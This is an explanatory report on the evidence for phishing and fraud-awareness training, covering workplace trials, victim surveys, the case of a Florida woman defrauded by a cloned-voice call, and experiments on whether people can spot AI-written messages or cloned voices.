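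Rozema and Davis also measured how hard each email was to recognise as phishing. They used the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that rates an email by the number of cues it contains, such as spelling mistakes, odd links and inconsistent formatting, and by how well its premise fits the recipient's work. An email with few cues and a plausible premise is rated hard. Members of the company's security staff rated the 19 emails before employees saw them. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

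The eight-point gap in click rates between easy and hard emails is nearly five times the effect of training in San Diego. AI-written phishing is likely to count as hard, and Rozema and Davis doubt the difficulty scale will remain useful once criminals' emails lack the usual flaws.

Training might help most with hard emails. In one result, its effect on clicks was nine to ten points better for hard emails than for easy ones. Rozema and Davis describe the overall interaction between training and difficulty as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the estimate depends on perhaps 170 untrained people who received a hard email, and it is one of several patterns the study tested. In San Diego, trained and untrained staff fell for the most persuasive email equally often.

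An earlier Purdue University poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), gives a more favourable account of what looks like the same trial. It describes the same three kinds of group, with about 4,000 people at a US-based international financial technology firm. The interactive group reported phishing 37% more often than the untrained group and 25% more often than the group with traditional training. In the paper on 12,511 employees, these differences are only 11% and 4%, and neither is significant. Neither document explains how the two are related, but the poster probably used an early subset of the data. If so, the results from the larger sample supersede it.

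### Why reviews of the research look better

Most published research reports that security training works. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2023), in *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods*, found 89 papers that tested a training programme, of which 62 reported positive effects and only five reported negative effects or none. In a later meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, pooled 69 studies. They express the effects as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

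| Outcome | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Attitudes, knowledge and other predictors of behaviour | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

At a d of 1.02, the average trained person scores higher than about 85% of untrained people, compared with 64% at a d of 0.36. Prümmer and colleagues conclude that current training shows a "clear inability" to change behaviour. The interval for behaviour includes zero, but it also includes 0.80, a large effect, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The pooled studies support a more modest conclusion, that training improves knowledge far more reliably than behaviour.

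Even 0.36 looks high beside the San Diego trial. The trial's 9.5% reduction in the odds of clicking converts to a d of about 0.06, a sixth of the pooled effect, using the standard formula that multiplies the logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π. Part of the difference comes from what the studies counted as behaviour. According to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, 33 of the pooled studies measured behaviour, some through click rates and others by asking participants what they did. In the earlier review, researchers who measured behaviour objectively mostly asked people to pick out phishing emails or fake websites, which on the ladder of outcomes is telling real from fake, not compliance.

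Small samples also inflate the published benefits of training. The median study in the 2023 review had 96 participants. Suppose a researcher splits 96 people into two equal groups and seven of the 48 untrained people click, a rate close to that of the San Diego control group. The result would be statistically significant only if none of the 48 trained people clicked. Studies this small can't reliably detect a realistic benefit, so those that report a significant one will usually overstate it. If studies that find nothing are also less likely to be published, the average published result will be too high. Reliably detecting a reduction of 1.7 percentage points with one test email per person would take about 6,000 people in each group.

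Many studies have no control group either. Of the 89 papers, 67 used designs such as testing the same people before and after training, and only 13 randomly assigned people to groups. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because some phishing emails draw far more clicks than others. At the San Diego click rates, a company that tested its staff with the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December would see its click rate fall from 30.8% to 1.8%, a 94% drop, even if nobody had learned anything.

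KnowBe4, which sells training and supplied the annual course in San Diego, announced in 2025 that training reduces click rates by 86% worldwide. Its figure compares organisations' click rates before and after training. Rozema and Davis point out that a firm can meet a target click rate of around 2% by choosing emails that are easy to spot. A year-long corporate study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), took a baseline before any mandatory training and then sent people a new email each month. Even with a baseline, researchers can't separate what people learned from changes in the emails unless they match the emails' difficulty or keep an untrained group.

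Laboratory studies have a different problem, which is that volunteers know the subject is security. In one study they spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas the typical employee in San Diego left within ten seconds. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication that reviewed more than a dozen studies, quotes one team calling its own laboratory results a "best-case" scenario. Such studies can show that people are able to learn the material, while workplace trials measure whether they learn and use it when they have other work to do. Other randomised workplace trials have had broadly similar results to the one in San Diego. Ho and colleagues cite one that found no significant difference over three rounds, and a 15-month study at a Swiss company in which trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones.

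### The case for training

Defenders of training say its main value is in getting people to report suspicious emails, which is a better argument than the claim that it prevents clicks. When one employee reports an email, the security team can delete it from everyone else's inbox, block the link and find out who has already clicked. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, because staff in San Diego had several ways to do it, so their trial is not evidence against this benefit.

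Verizon's *2025 DBIR* (2025), an annual report on data breaches, found that users trained in the previous 30 days reported about 21% of simulated phishing emails, against 5% for other users. Each training reduced clicks by only 5% in relative terms. Verizon argues that the weak results in San Diego may reflect a university campus with few security resources, and notes that its own data cover more than 7,000 organisations.

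That objection is wrong about the trial, which took place among doctors, nurses and office staff in a hospital system. It also fits badly with the null result at a regulated financial company. More importantly, Verizon acknowledges that it did not analyse causation. Organisations that have just trained their staff may also be the ones with a convenient reporting button, an active security team and managers who praise people for using the button.

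The financial technology trial removes these differences by randomising people within one company. Reporting rose only from 8.9% to 9.7%, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of 3.5, so even its upper end is far below a fourfold increase. Timing might explain the gap, since the trial's test emails arrived up to three months after the course, while Verizon counted only training in the last 30 days. If it does, the benefit depends on frequent reminders.

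Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about clicks in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, an experiment with a company's employees. They think embedded training works by repeatedly reminding employees that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the content. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, people who received lessons did no better than people who got only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Making training mandatory did not help the most susceptible staff. Kari Kostiainen, one of the researchers, told Cybersecurity Dive that "the emphasis could be on reminders and reporting".

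The value of extra reporting depends on how many people receive the email. If criminals send it to 1,000 employees, a 5% reporting rate gives the security team 50 reports, and the 160 more from a 21% rate add little. If they send it to five people who decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 23% at a 5% rate and 69% at a 21% rate. The security team would also have to respond almost at once. At the financial company, the first report came before the first click for about half of the emails that drew both, typically by half an hour.

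### What these results mean for the public

Some of the workplace evidence probably understates how much a public campaign could help consumers. A company may suffer a serious breach because one employee in twenty clicked, but each household mostly bears its own losses. Among the public, the 1.7-point reduction in San Diego would mean about an eighth fewer people falling for phishing, which could be well worth the cost of a campaign. Consumers also have their own money at stake, whereas UC San Diego Health had assured staff that failing a simulation would not affect their jobs.

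Other differences make the results too optimistic as a guide to the public. The benefit in San Diego came from monthly simulated attacks, which no government sends to its citizens. Reporting protects colleagues because an employer controls everyone's inbox, but a person who reports a scam call can't stop the same caller from ringing someone else. The public also faces attacks by phone and text. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the median success rate for simulated attacks by voice, text and similar channels was 40% higher than for email, although this is based on only 35 campaigns.

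A click also doesn't necessarily lead to a loss. In Hydari and colleagues' data, 12.5% of emails led to a click, but in the campaigns that asked for login details, only 3.0% led someone to enter them. Training might have a larger or smaller effect on that later decision than on the click, but neither randomised trial measured this. Neither trial tested the fake family emergencies that voice-clone warnings usually describe, either. Rozema and Davis left them out, after consulting the company's management, because of the distress such messages would cause.

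The comparison is also limited because the lessons mostly taught employees to notice warning signs in an email, a skill that becomes less useful as those signs disappear. The FTC's advice to hang up and call a known number doesn't depend on noticing anything wrong. Employees' failure to spot a convincing email about vacation policy is therefore weak evidence about whether a family would use a call-back check. However, staff closed their lessons quickly, which suggests that it may be hard to teach the check on a web page.

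## Why do people who know the advice fail to follow it?

An employee who closes a lesson after ten seconds never learns the advice in it. But many victims of phone fraud had already heard about the fraud and paid anyway. The case of Sharon Brightwell, a recently retired woman in Dover, Florida, shows when a victim would need to think of the advice and what can get in the way.

### A call in Florida

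Brightwell's phone rang on 9 July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell*. Most of the story comes from a local television report, WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025). The caller, a young woman, sobbed that she had hit a pregnant woman with her car while texting. "I know my daughter's cry," Brightwell said afterwards. To resist at this point, she would have needed the FTC's advice not to trust the voice. But the number on the screen looked like her daughter's, which seemed to confirm what she heard. In FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, however, the caller explained why she was ringing from another number.

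A man then came on the line, said he was the daughter's lawyer and asked for $15,000 in cash as bail. A call-back check would have ended the fraud, because the real daughter, April Monroe, was at work with her phone. But the sobbing woman had already said that the police had taken her phone, so calling it must have looked pointless.

The "lawyer" told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, because doing so could affect her daughter's credit. She needed to remember that a demand for secrecy suggests fraud, but his reason made an honest answer to a bank clerk seem harmful to her daughter. When he asked whether she could manage the sum, she replied, "Not really, but yes," according to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice*.

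Brightwell put the cash in a box, and a driver collected it from her house. The FTC's 2023 warning lists wire transfers, cryptocurrency and gift cards as suspicious ways to pay, but not cash handed to a courier. She told FOX 13 that she had a "sick feeling" as the car pulled away.

The callers soon rang back to say that the unborn child had died and that its family wanted another $30,000. Brightwell's grandson was with her, but The Independent reports that he was panicking as much as she was until his mother texted him on her lunch break. In WFLA's version, a family friend called Brightwell with her real daughter on the line. In both accounts, the fraud ended as soon as Brightwell's family heard from Monroe.

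None of these reports says whether Brightwell had seen a warning, so the case isn't evidence that one failed. Warnings were available, including the *Summer Scams Series* from the Florida Attorney General's Office, which had described cloned-voice calls to parents. Detectives also had not publicly confirmed the use of AI, though the family believes the callers copied Monroe's voice from social media.

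### What victims already knew

Better evidence that knowledge can fail to protect people comes from Japan, where callers often pose as a son or grandson in trouble and local police forces question victims afterwards. Aichi Prefectural Police (2022) surveyed 628 people defrauded in 2021, and Nagano Prefectural Police (2026) surveyed 226 of the 276 victims of phone fraud in 2025. Shiga Prefectural Police (2023) and Kagoshima Prefecture published smaller surveys. Not every victim answered every question.

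| Survey | Victims | Knew of the fraud | Thought they were safe | Consulted nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aichi | 628 | 92.5% (fake-relative calls only) | 86.7%, including people who had never considered it | Not reported |
| Shiga | 104 | 96% | 79% | Not reported |
| Kagoshima | 106 | 93%, including 36% who knew a little | 88% | 63% |
| Nagano | 226 | Not reported | 90% | About 90% |

The police surveyed only victims, so these figures don't show that knowledge is useless. Suppose 97% of people who receive such calls know about the fraud, and knowing halves their chance of paying. People who knew would still make up 94% of the victims.

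The surveys suggest that many victims had heard of these frauds without knowing how they worked. In Shiga, 100 victims had heard of this family of frauds, but only 23 of them knew the method used on them. Aichi Prefectural Police (2023) asked victims who knew the method why it had not helped. One had heard the name "refund fraud" without learning how it worked. Another expected the caller to pose as a son, and so believed one who posed as a grandson. In Kagoshima, 84% of victims had received a warning about phone fraud, yet 61 of the 106 said that knowing the method would have stopped them.

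A warning that describes one scam story can leave people vulnerable to the next. To be useful against all of them, it has to tie the advice to something the stories share, such as a request for money.

### Remembering the advice during the call

In the COM-B model, recalling advice under pressure is part of capability. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues argue that scammers' emotional appeals stop people from thinking carefully, and so from remembering warnings. They cite a survey by Japan's National Police Agency in which 70.7% of victims knew how the scammers operated, but 67.4% never considered during the scam that they might be dealing with a scammer.

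The experiment in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) did not try to make anyone emotional, although it is often taken as evidence about emotion. A committee of officials, companies and researchers cites it that way in the FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024). Daiku and colleagues warned some of their online participants about an invented "black background effect", in which white letters on black supposedly make readers gullible and con artists exploit this. Everyone then saw a minute-long advertisement for bottled water, in white letters on black. Half read it carefully while the others did arithmetic, and all rated how manipulative the advertiser was on a seven-point scale.

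Among careful readers, the average rating was 4.20 without the warning and 5.01 with it, compared with 4.35 and 4.47 among people doing sums. Distraction removed most of the warning's effect, but the interaction between the two explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings among the 162 people analysed, and a smaller pilot did not find this interaction. Daiku and colleagues call their results inconclusive. A caller who never stops talking is certainly a distraction, but applying a result about arithmetic to a terrified person is an inference.

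In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) had 231 people play a rigged computer game that left some excited by winning money, some upset by losing it and some calm. After each round, participants rated an advertisement that the FTC had judged misleading. Excited and upset players rated themselves more likely to buy the products than calm players did, although they found the advertisements no more believable.

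This result is weaker than it looks. It covers only players whose mood changed as intended, a little over half of the two aroused groups. People who get worked up over a game may differ in other ways from those who don't, so leaving out the others partly undoes the random assignment. The experiment measured what players said they intended to do, and nobody had received a warning, so it doesn't test whether people recall one. Kircanski and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fear made people more cautious and anger made them less so, but for a mother in Brightwell's position, paying seems to be the cautious choice.

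Victims' own accounts suggest a simpler problem, that they see no reason to use the advice. In Kagoshima, 51% of victims felt no suspicion when the caller first made contact. *Mental States*, a 2022 study based on interviews with victims, found the same lack of suspicion during payment. Some people saw a warning on the payment platform but took it for a general notice or a fault because they did not think they were being defrauded.

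Advice that begins "if you suspect a scam" doesn't help someone who suspects nothing. A warning would have to give people a trigger they will notice even while they believe the caller, such as "if anyone phones to ask for money, hang up and ring them back". It might also have to make them practise. Daiku and colleagues cite a 2016 laboratory experiment by Smith, Floerke and Thomas, which found that practice at retrieving information protects memory against stress, but the experiment did not involve fraud.

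### How quickly lessons fade

In Bullée, Montoya and colleagues' *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, four students phoned 48 academics at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, told them their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program to fix it. Some had earlier received a leaflet about phone scams and a card holder with a printed warning to verify all requests.

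| Warning | Ran the program |
|---|---|
| None remembered | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 (55%) |

The study by Bullée and colleagues measured whether people complied with a staged scam, so it is closer to real fraud than any advertisement rating. But its groups were tiny. An exact test, which suits small groups better than the test they used, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between the one-week group and the group that got no warning, and about the same for the difference between the one-week and two-week groups.

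The result is also odd evidence of forgetting, because Bullée and colleagues counted people as warned only if they remembered receiving the material, and moved the rest into the unwarned group. All six warned people who complied after two weeks therefore remembered receiving the leaflet. The caller had asked them for the number on the back of their staff card, so some may have had the printed warning in their hands. If the decline is real, it was in people's readiness to apply the advice to the call they were on.

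The effects of longer training last longer. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) followed staff at a German state surveying office who attended a mandatory three- to four-hour security tutorial. Different groups judged 20 email screenshots, half of them phishing, at different times. Their average ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails (d′) was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 immediately after it and 1.60 four months later. Response bias did not change significantly, so staff had become more accurate, not just more suspicious.

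At six and eight months, scores were no longer significantly better than before the tutorial. But the study tested only 37 people at six months, compared with 72 beforehand, so it would usually miss a gain smaller than about 0.4, and some benefit may have remained. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education*, still found a significant gain after five months. The staff in all these tests knew they were looking for phishing, so the scores show how long the skill lasts in good conditions.

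Brightwell's call came more than two years after the FTC's warning of March 2023. Nobody has measured how much people remember of a short article after that long, but these results give little reason to expect much. A campaign could repeat its message or leave people with a reminder, such as a note beside the phone. Even a printed reminder can fail. The Dutch card holder had advice to verify all requests printed on it, but six of the 11 people warned two weeks earlier still complied.

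### Having the chance to check

Fraudsters try to leave people no chance to check. Ibaraki Prefecture's *警察官をかたるオレオレ詐欺被害にあわないためのポイント*, advice on callers who pose as police officers, includes phone fraudsters' answers about their methods. They said that in the final stage they kept victims on the line until they had the money, so that victims had no time to think or consult anyone. They also said they did not call again if someone hung up. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson argue that a phone scam can be more effective than an email partly because a live conversation presses people to answer quickly.

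But isolation explains only part of the problem. When Nagano's police asked victims why they had consulted nobody, about 70% said they believed the caller, and only about 10% said the caller had told them not to. People could often have asked for advice but saw no need. Being with someone doesn't always protect people either, as the case of Brightwell's grandson shows. In Kagoshima, 37% of victims had consulted someone, although the survey doesn't record whether they did so before they paid.

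To overcome this obstacle, a warning would have to get people to check the story with someone other than the caller. It should say whom to ring and what to do if the relative doesn't answer. It should also explain that the caller will say the relative's phone is broken or that the police have it, and tell people to ring it anyway.

### "It won't happen to me"

The remaining obstacles concern motivation. In a 2016 survey of more than 2,000 adults in the United States and Canada, 83% said other people were more likely than they were to be scammed. Fletcher and Pessanha (2016), in *Cracking the Invulnerability Illusion*, call this optimism bias, the tendency to think bad things happen to others. People who feel safe have little reason to learn advice or apply it.

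The 83% doesn't prove that anyone is mistaken, because if a tenth of the population runs most of the risk, the other nine-tenths are right to think themselves safer than average. According to Scambusters' *Millennials more vulnerable to scammers than older people, says new study*, Pessanha has also said that older people may be the one group without the bias, because they have heard so often that they are at risk. The Japanese surveys suggest that older people do have it. At least 536 of Aichi's 628 victims were 70 or over, and most of the 628 had thought themselves safe or had never considered the risk.

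Victims might say this simply because nearly everyone would. A study that Aichi Prefectural Police published in 2022 partly addresses that objection. Two psychologists compared 397 victims with 84 people who had seen through a scam. The victims were more confident that they would not be defrauded, and were also more trusting and lonelier. But the police questioned both groups afterward, so the outcome of each encounter could have influenced the answers.

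Telling people they are at risk may not change their minds. The FTC's committee describes a test of four kinds of health message, none of which reduced optimism bias, even when they listed risk factors that people might recognise in themselves. There is limited evidence that hearing about other people's experiences helps. It would be safer to give advice that works for people who still feel invulnerable. Ringing back can be presented as something sensible families do whenever money comes up, just as confident drivers wear seat belts.

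### When the warning and the scam come from the same source

Banks, police forces and governments issue most warnings, and scammers impersonate all of them, so trust in these institutions can also help scammers. This may be a problem with Spar Nord's message to its clients.

There is good evidence that impersonating a trusted organisation works. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a 2022 review, reports that official names and logos make older adults more trusting and more likely to comply. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, a 2019 field study, found that faking the caller's number was highly effective. Even an offer to let the victim check the story can be a trick. The fraudsters in Ibaraki said victims often trusted them once they gave a real organisation's phone number and suggested confirming the story.

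It is less clear that impersonation weakens the warnings themselves. In the nearest experiment the FTC's committee cites, a friendly researcher in a shopping area asked people to fill in a questionnaire. Every page carried a warning never to share personal data or bank information, but people who saw it were not significantly less likely to give their bank account number. However, the researcher was not posing as the warning's author, and the committee lists the choice of messenger as a question for future research.

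If the problem is real, the institution has to tell people to hang up even on calls that seem to come from the institution itself, and to ring the number on their card. Cloned voices often impersonate relatives, so relatives could also give the warning. A daughter can tell her mother in person to hang up and ring her back, even if the caller sounds like her and is crying.

### The cost of following advice

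People may also ignore advice because it isn't worth the trouble. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument in 2009 in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Everyone who follows security advice spends time on it, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Suppose an attack catches 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average user then loses six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than a second a day to follow takes more of users' time than the attack does.

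The argument has some force against campaigns about cloned voices. The FBI's figure for losses in AI-related distress scams in 2025 was a little over $5 million, or about two cents for each American adult. At an assumed $30 an hour, two cents is the value of a little over two seconds of a person's time. If every adult spent one minute reading a warning, that time would be worth about 26 times the reported losses.

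Advice differs, though, in how often people have to follow it. Looking for signs of fraud in every email takes time every day, while a call-back check takes a few minutes on the rare occasions when a caller asks for money. The check also works against impersonators who don't use AI. Reported losses to people posing as government officials alone came to $798 million, or about $3 per adult, which would justify spending six minutes a year on the same terms. Many victims never report their losses, and an average hides how badly one household can suffer, as Brightwell did when she lost her savings. Herley's reasoning is therefore a good objection to long lists of warning signs, but not to a single rule about requests for money.

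People who know they should hang up and call back may be deterred less by the time it takes than by the fear of abandoning or offending someone. If the caller really is a daughter in custody, hanging up leaves her alone when she most needs help, and an employee who calls back to check a payment may seem to be accusing the boss of lying. We can only guess how often this deters people, but a warning could help by encouraging families and colleagues to agree beforehand that nobody will take offence at a check. It could also point out that a relative who really has been arrested will still be in custody five minutes later.

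## Can people spot an AI-written message or a cloned voice, and does a warning about AI help?

Families that always call back don't have to judge whether a voice is real, but much of the advice about AI fraud asks people to spot fakes by listening for odd speech or looking for clumsy writing. This advice protects people only if they can tell AI-generated voices and messages from human ones, and if they then refuse the requests in the fakes. Experiments cast doubt on both conditions.

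### Messages without mistakes

Poor spelling and unusual wording used to give many phishing emails away, but AI is changing that, as Gowdridge (2026), the University of Leicester's chief financial officer, notes in *Fraud and AI*. Mistakes in a message supposedly from a bank are still a reason for suspicion, but correct writing is no longer a sign that the message is genuine.

AI also makes it cheap to tailor a phishing message to its recipient, which is called spear phishing. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of email on 101 participants. According to The Debrief, a science news site, 12% clicked the link in generic phishing emails, compared with 54% for personalised emails written by AI and 56% for AI emails that a human had improved. The AI did about as well as human experts, but with roughly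 25 people in each group, the 54% could easily have been 35% or 70%, so the experiment can't show that they are equally good. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance, but it mostly reflects personalisation, which the generic emails lacked.

Older people clicked less often in a test described in Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025). Reporters and Fred Heiding, who led the spear-phishing experiment, sent nine chatbot-written emails to 108 American volunteers. About 11% of the volunteers clicked, and five of the emails drew clicks. The test measured actual clicks, though by people who had agreed to take part in a study. The reporters chose the nine most promising emails from several dozen and tested no human-written ones, so the result doesn't show that AI made the emails more effective.

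Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, was one of the people who clicked. The email he received offered seniors savings on groceries and household services. He could not explain to Reuters why he clicked, and said, "I don't really need a discount." Nothing in his account suggests that he had considered who or what wrote the email.

People who do consider whether AI wrote a message are not much good at telling. In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) gave 25 volunteers personalised text messages, half written by GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and half by students on a course about deception. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, reports that the volunteers identified the AI-written messages correctly in 52% of 300 judgements. Guessing would have given 50%, and the margin of error is about six points either way.

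Some volunteers thought AI writes too formally, and others that it writes too generically. Some took perfect grammar as a sign of a machine and typos as proof of a person. By that reasoning, a spelling mistake, which used to be a sign of fraud, makes a message seem human. Emojis were a strong clue, appearing in 66% of the AI's messages and only 2% of the students'. Only five volunteers mentioned them, and three of those thought they pointed to a human. A campaign could teach this clue, but it would be useless as soon as criminals asked the model to leave emojis out.

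The volunteers also sorted the messages by how likely they were to click, and the topic mattered more than the author. They said they would click on messages about work 38% of the time, compared with 19% for messages about hobbies. The figures were 28% for GPT-4's messages and 21% for the students', a difference that could be due to chance. The volunteers weren't using phones in this experiment, so these figures reflect only what they said they would do.

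Even a reader who could always recognise AI writing could not tell from that alone whether a message was fraudulent, because honest businesses use language models to write to their customers and many criminals still write their own messages.

### Judging a voice

Unlike text, a familiar voice is something people treat as proof of who is speaking. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, measured how reliable that proof is. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using only two recorded prompts from each speaker. They then played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. They did not tell the listeners that some voices might be artificial.

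| Pair of recordings | Typical listener's share of "same person" answers (median) |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, recognising a voice is much weaker evidence of who is calling if a fraudster could have cloned it. Listeners hear a match nearly every time when the caller is genuine and 11% of the time when the caller is an impostor who sounds similar, which was the best a fraudster could hope for before cloning. A match is therefore about nine times as likely from the genuine person as from that impostor, but only 1.2 times as likely (100% / 83%) if the impostor has a clone. Suppose a father thinks, before he has paid attention to the voice, that a call is equally likely to be real or fake. If he then recognises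 his daughter's voice, he could be 90% sure it is her if an impostor could only sound similar, and 55% sure if an impostor would have a clone.

The calculation uses strangers' voices, each heard for a few seconds. A father knows his daughter's voice far better and might notice a flaw, but he would be frightened and hearing it over a phone line, perhaps through sobs.

In a second test, Barrington and colleagues asked 300 other listeners whether single clips were real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly labelled 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. That is a hit rate (H) of 60.8% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 32.6%, which gives a discrimination (d′) of about 0.7 and a response bias (c) close to zero. People could hear some difference, but they missed about two in five clones even though spotting them was their only task. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech.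 A fraudster who plays a few seconds of crying and then cuts the voice off, as Deborah Del Mastro's caller did, gives the victim little speech to judge.

Barrington and colleagues also list earlier experiments, with older cloning tools, in which people were right 70% to 80% of the time. The designs differ too much to prove that accuracy has declined, but the software has kept improving, so campaign planners should not expect the public to do better. Another 2025 experiment, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared 40 human voices with 40 AI voices speaking whole sentences. Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reported it as showing that the average listener can no longer tell them apart.

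All of these clips were ordinary speech, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize. Two AI voices and two American men each read their scripts both calmly and urgently, making 16 clips, and 22 listeners labelled each clip human or AI. They were right 37.5% of the time. Most listeners labelled six of the eight AI clips human and five of the eight human clips AI.

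Bhatti and colleagues report a d′ of about zero, which is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figure. When half the clips are fake, a d′ of zero normally goes with 50% accuracy. An accuracy of 37.5% on both kinds of clip would give a d′ of about −0.6, meaning that listeners could hear a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The listeners' explanations make that plausible. They relied on pauses, filler words, changes of pace and signs of emotion, but the researchers had written "ums" and repetitions into the scripts for both kinds of voice. The men reading aloud may have sounded more stilted than the software. With 22 listeners and four voices, the experiment is only suggestive, and its result may be specific to those voices.

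The listeners often gave wrong answers with moderate to high confidence, which should worry anyone planning a campaign. AARP warned about the same gap between confidence and skill. Advice to listen for unnatural pauses would have made some listeners more confident without making them any better at recognizing cloned voices.

### Can people learn to hear the difference?

People may do badly because nobody has taught them to recognise cloned voices. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, using scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 30 young Mandarin speakers throughout the experiment. The participants judged 297 sentences, some spoken by three people and some by clones of those people's voices. They then listened for about 12 minutes to stories labelled "human" or "AI" and judged 297 new sentences.

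After the training, one measure of brain activity differed between human and AI speech at three moments, all within about half a second of the sound. Two other analyses of the recordings found little difference, and the participants' answers barely improved. Yang and colleagues conclude that the auditory system had begun to register differences that listeners could not yet use, and they hope that better training could help listeners use them.

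That hope is reasonable, because the training was weak. Participants only listened, and never guessed and found out whether they were right. But the conditions were also much easier than those of a phone call, with quiet surroundings, good earphones and the same three speakers in training and test. Quinn's *Too Authentic to be Synthetic* reports that Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee, points to studies in which teaching people to detect fakes improved their performance by only about 3%. Kirk thinks it may be almost impossible, and expensive, to train the public to do this reliably. Any skill people did acquire would also be specific to that year's software.

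### Telling people what AI can do

Kirk tried a simpler approach, telling people what AI voices can do instead of teaching them how the voices sound. He had noticed that Scottish listeners tended to take AI voices for human, particularly when the voice spoke in local dialect. In his experiment *"Eh? Aye!"* (2025), 100 mostly Scottish listeners told human from AI-enhanced voices better than chance, but the bias remained. He thinks this is because speech technology has never sounded like them, so people who expect a computer voice to be robotic and American don't suspect one that speaks like a neighbour in Dundee.

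Kirk (2026), in *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'*, ran two experiments, each with 150 Scottish participants who labelled recorded voices "Human" or "AI", some after reading a short message. In the first experiment, a message saying that AI can now produce authentic Scottish accents and dialects significantly reduced the number of "Human" answers. Kirk's online materials also include a "negative" version of the message, presumably about what AI does badly.

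In the second experiment, one message warned that AI voices could be used to deceive people, and another combined that warning with the message about AI's skill. The combined message reduced "Human" answers, but the warning alone had no measurable effect. This makes sense if Kirk is right about people's expectations. A listener who believes no machine can speak Dundonian can take a warning about AI voices seriously and still trust a caller who speaks it, because the warning doesn't seem to apply.

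Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* reports that the message made participants more cautious and less likely to take a Scottish-sounding AI voice for a person, but no better at telling AI voices from human ones. In signal detection terms, their response criterion (c) fell and their sensitivity (d′) did not rise.

Quinn writes that Kirk's messages roughly doubled how often people recognised synthetic voices. But if people became no better at telling synthetic voices from real ones, they must also have mistaken more genuine Scottish speakers for machines.

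The evidence that the plain warning failed is weaker than the evidence that the other message worked. If Kirk divided each experiment equally between two messages and no message, each group had about 50 people. Groups that small can reliably show only differences of more than half a standard deviation, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect of the warning. The other message's success may not carry over to real calls, where nobody asks people whether the voice is AI. Participants read that AI can imitate Scottish accents and were then asked that question about each voice, so they may have answered "AI" more often partly because the message suggested it.

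Kirk also measured only how participants labeled the voices. Nobody asked them for money or a password, so Kirk did not test whether those who answered "AI" more often would have refused a request. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, because participants heard the voices just after reading the message.

Still, the experiments reveal a belief that campaigns have mostly ignored. Warnings about voice clones usually describe a copy of a relative's voice. Kirk told Quinn that a generic AI voice with the right local accent would be cheaper for criminals, because they need no recording of a particular person. He said it could also make a caller sound like an employee of the local bank branch. He had not seen a scam that used this method, and worried about giving criminals the idea.

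### The story and the voice

Researchers have to ask people what they would do to find out whether being suspicious of a voice protects them. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults. Each participant heard or read one scam call, chosen at random from five stories in AI and human versions, and said whether they would do what the caller asked. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might, but 36% said so when the call was from a sister in distress, in a cloned voice.

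Participants made simulated choices at a computer, and "might" covers everyone who was unsure. A real call is more frightening, which could push the figure up, but real targets can hang up in the first ten seconds, while participants had to consider the whole request. The percentages are therefore better for comparing scams than for predicting how many people would pay.

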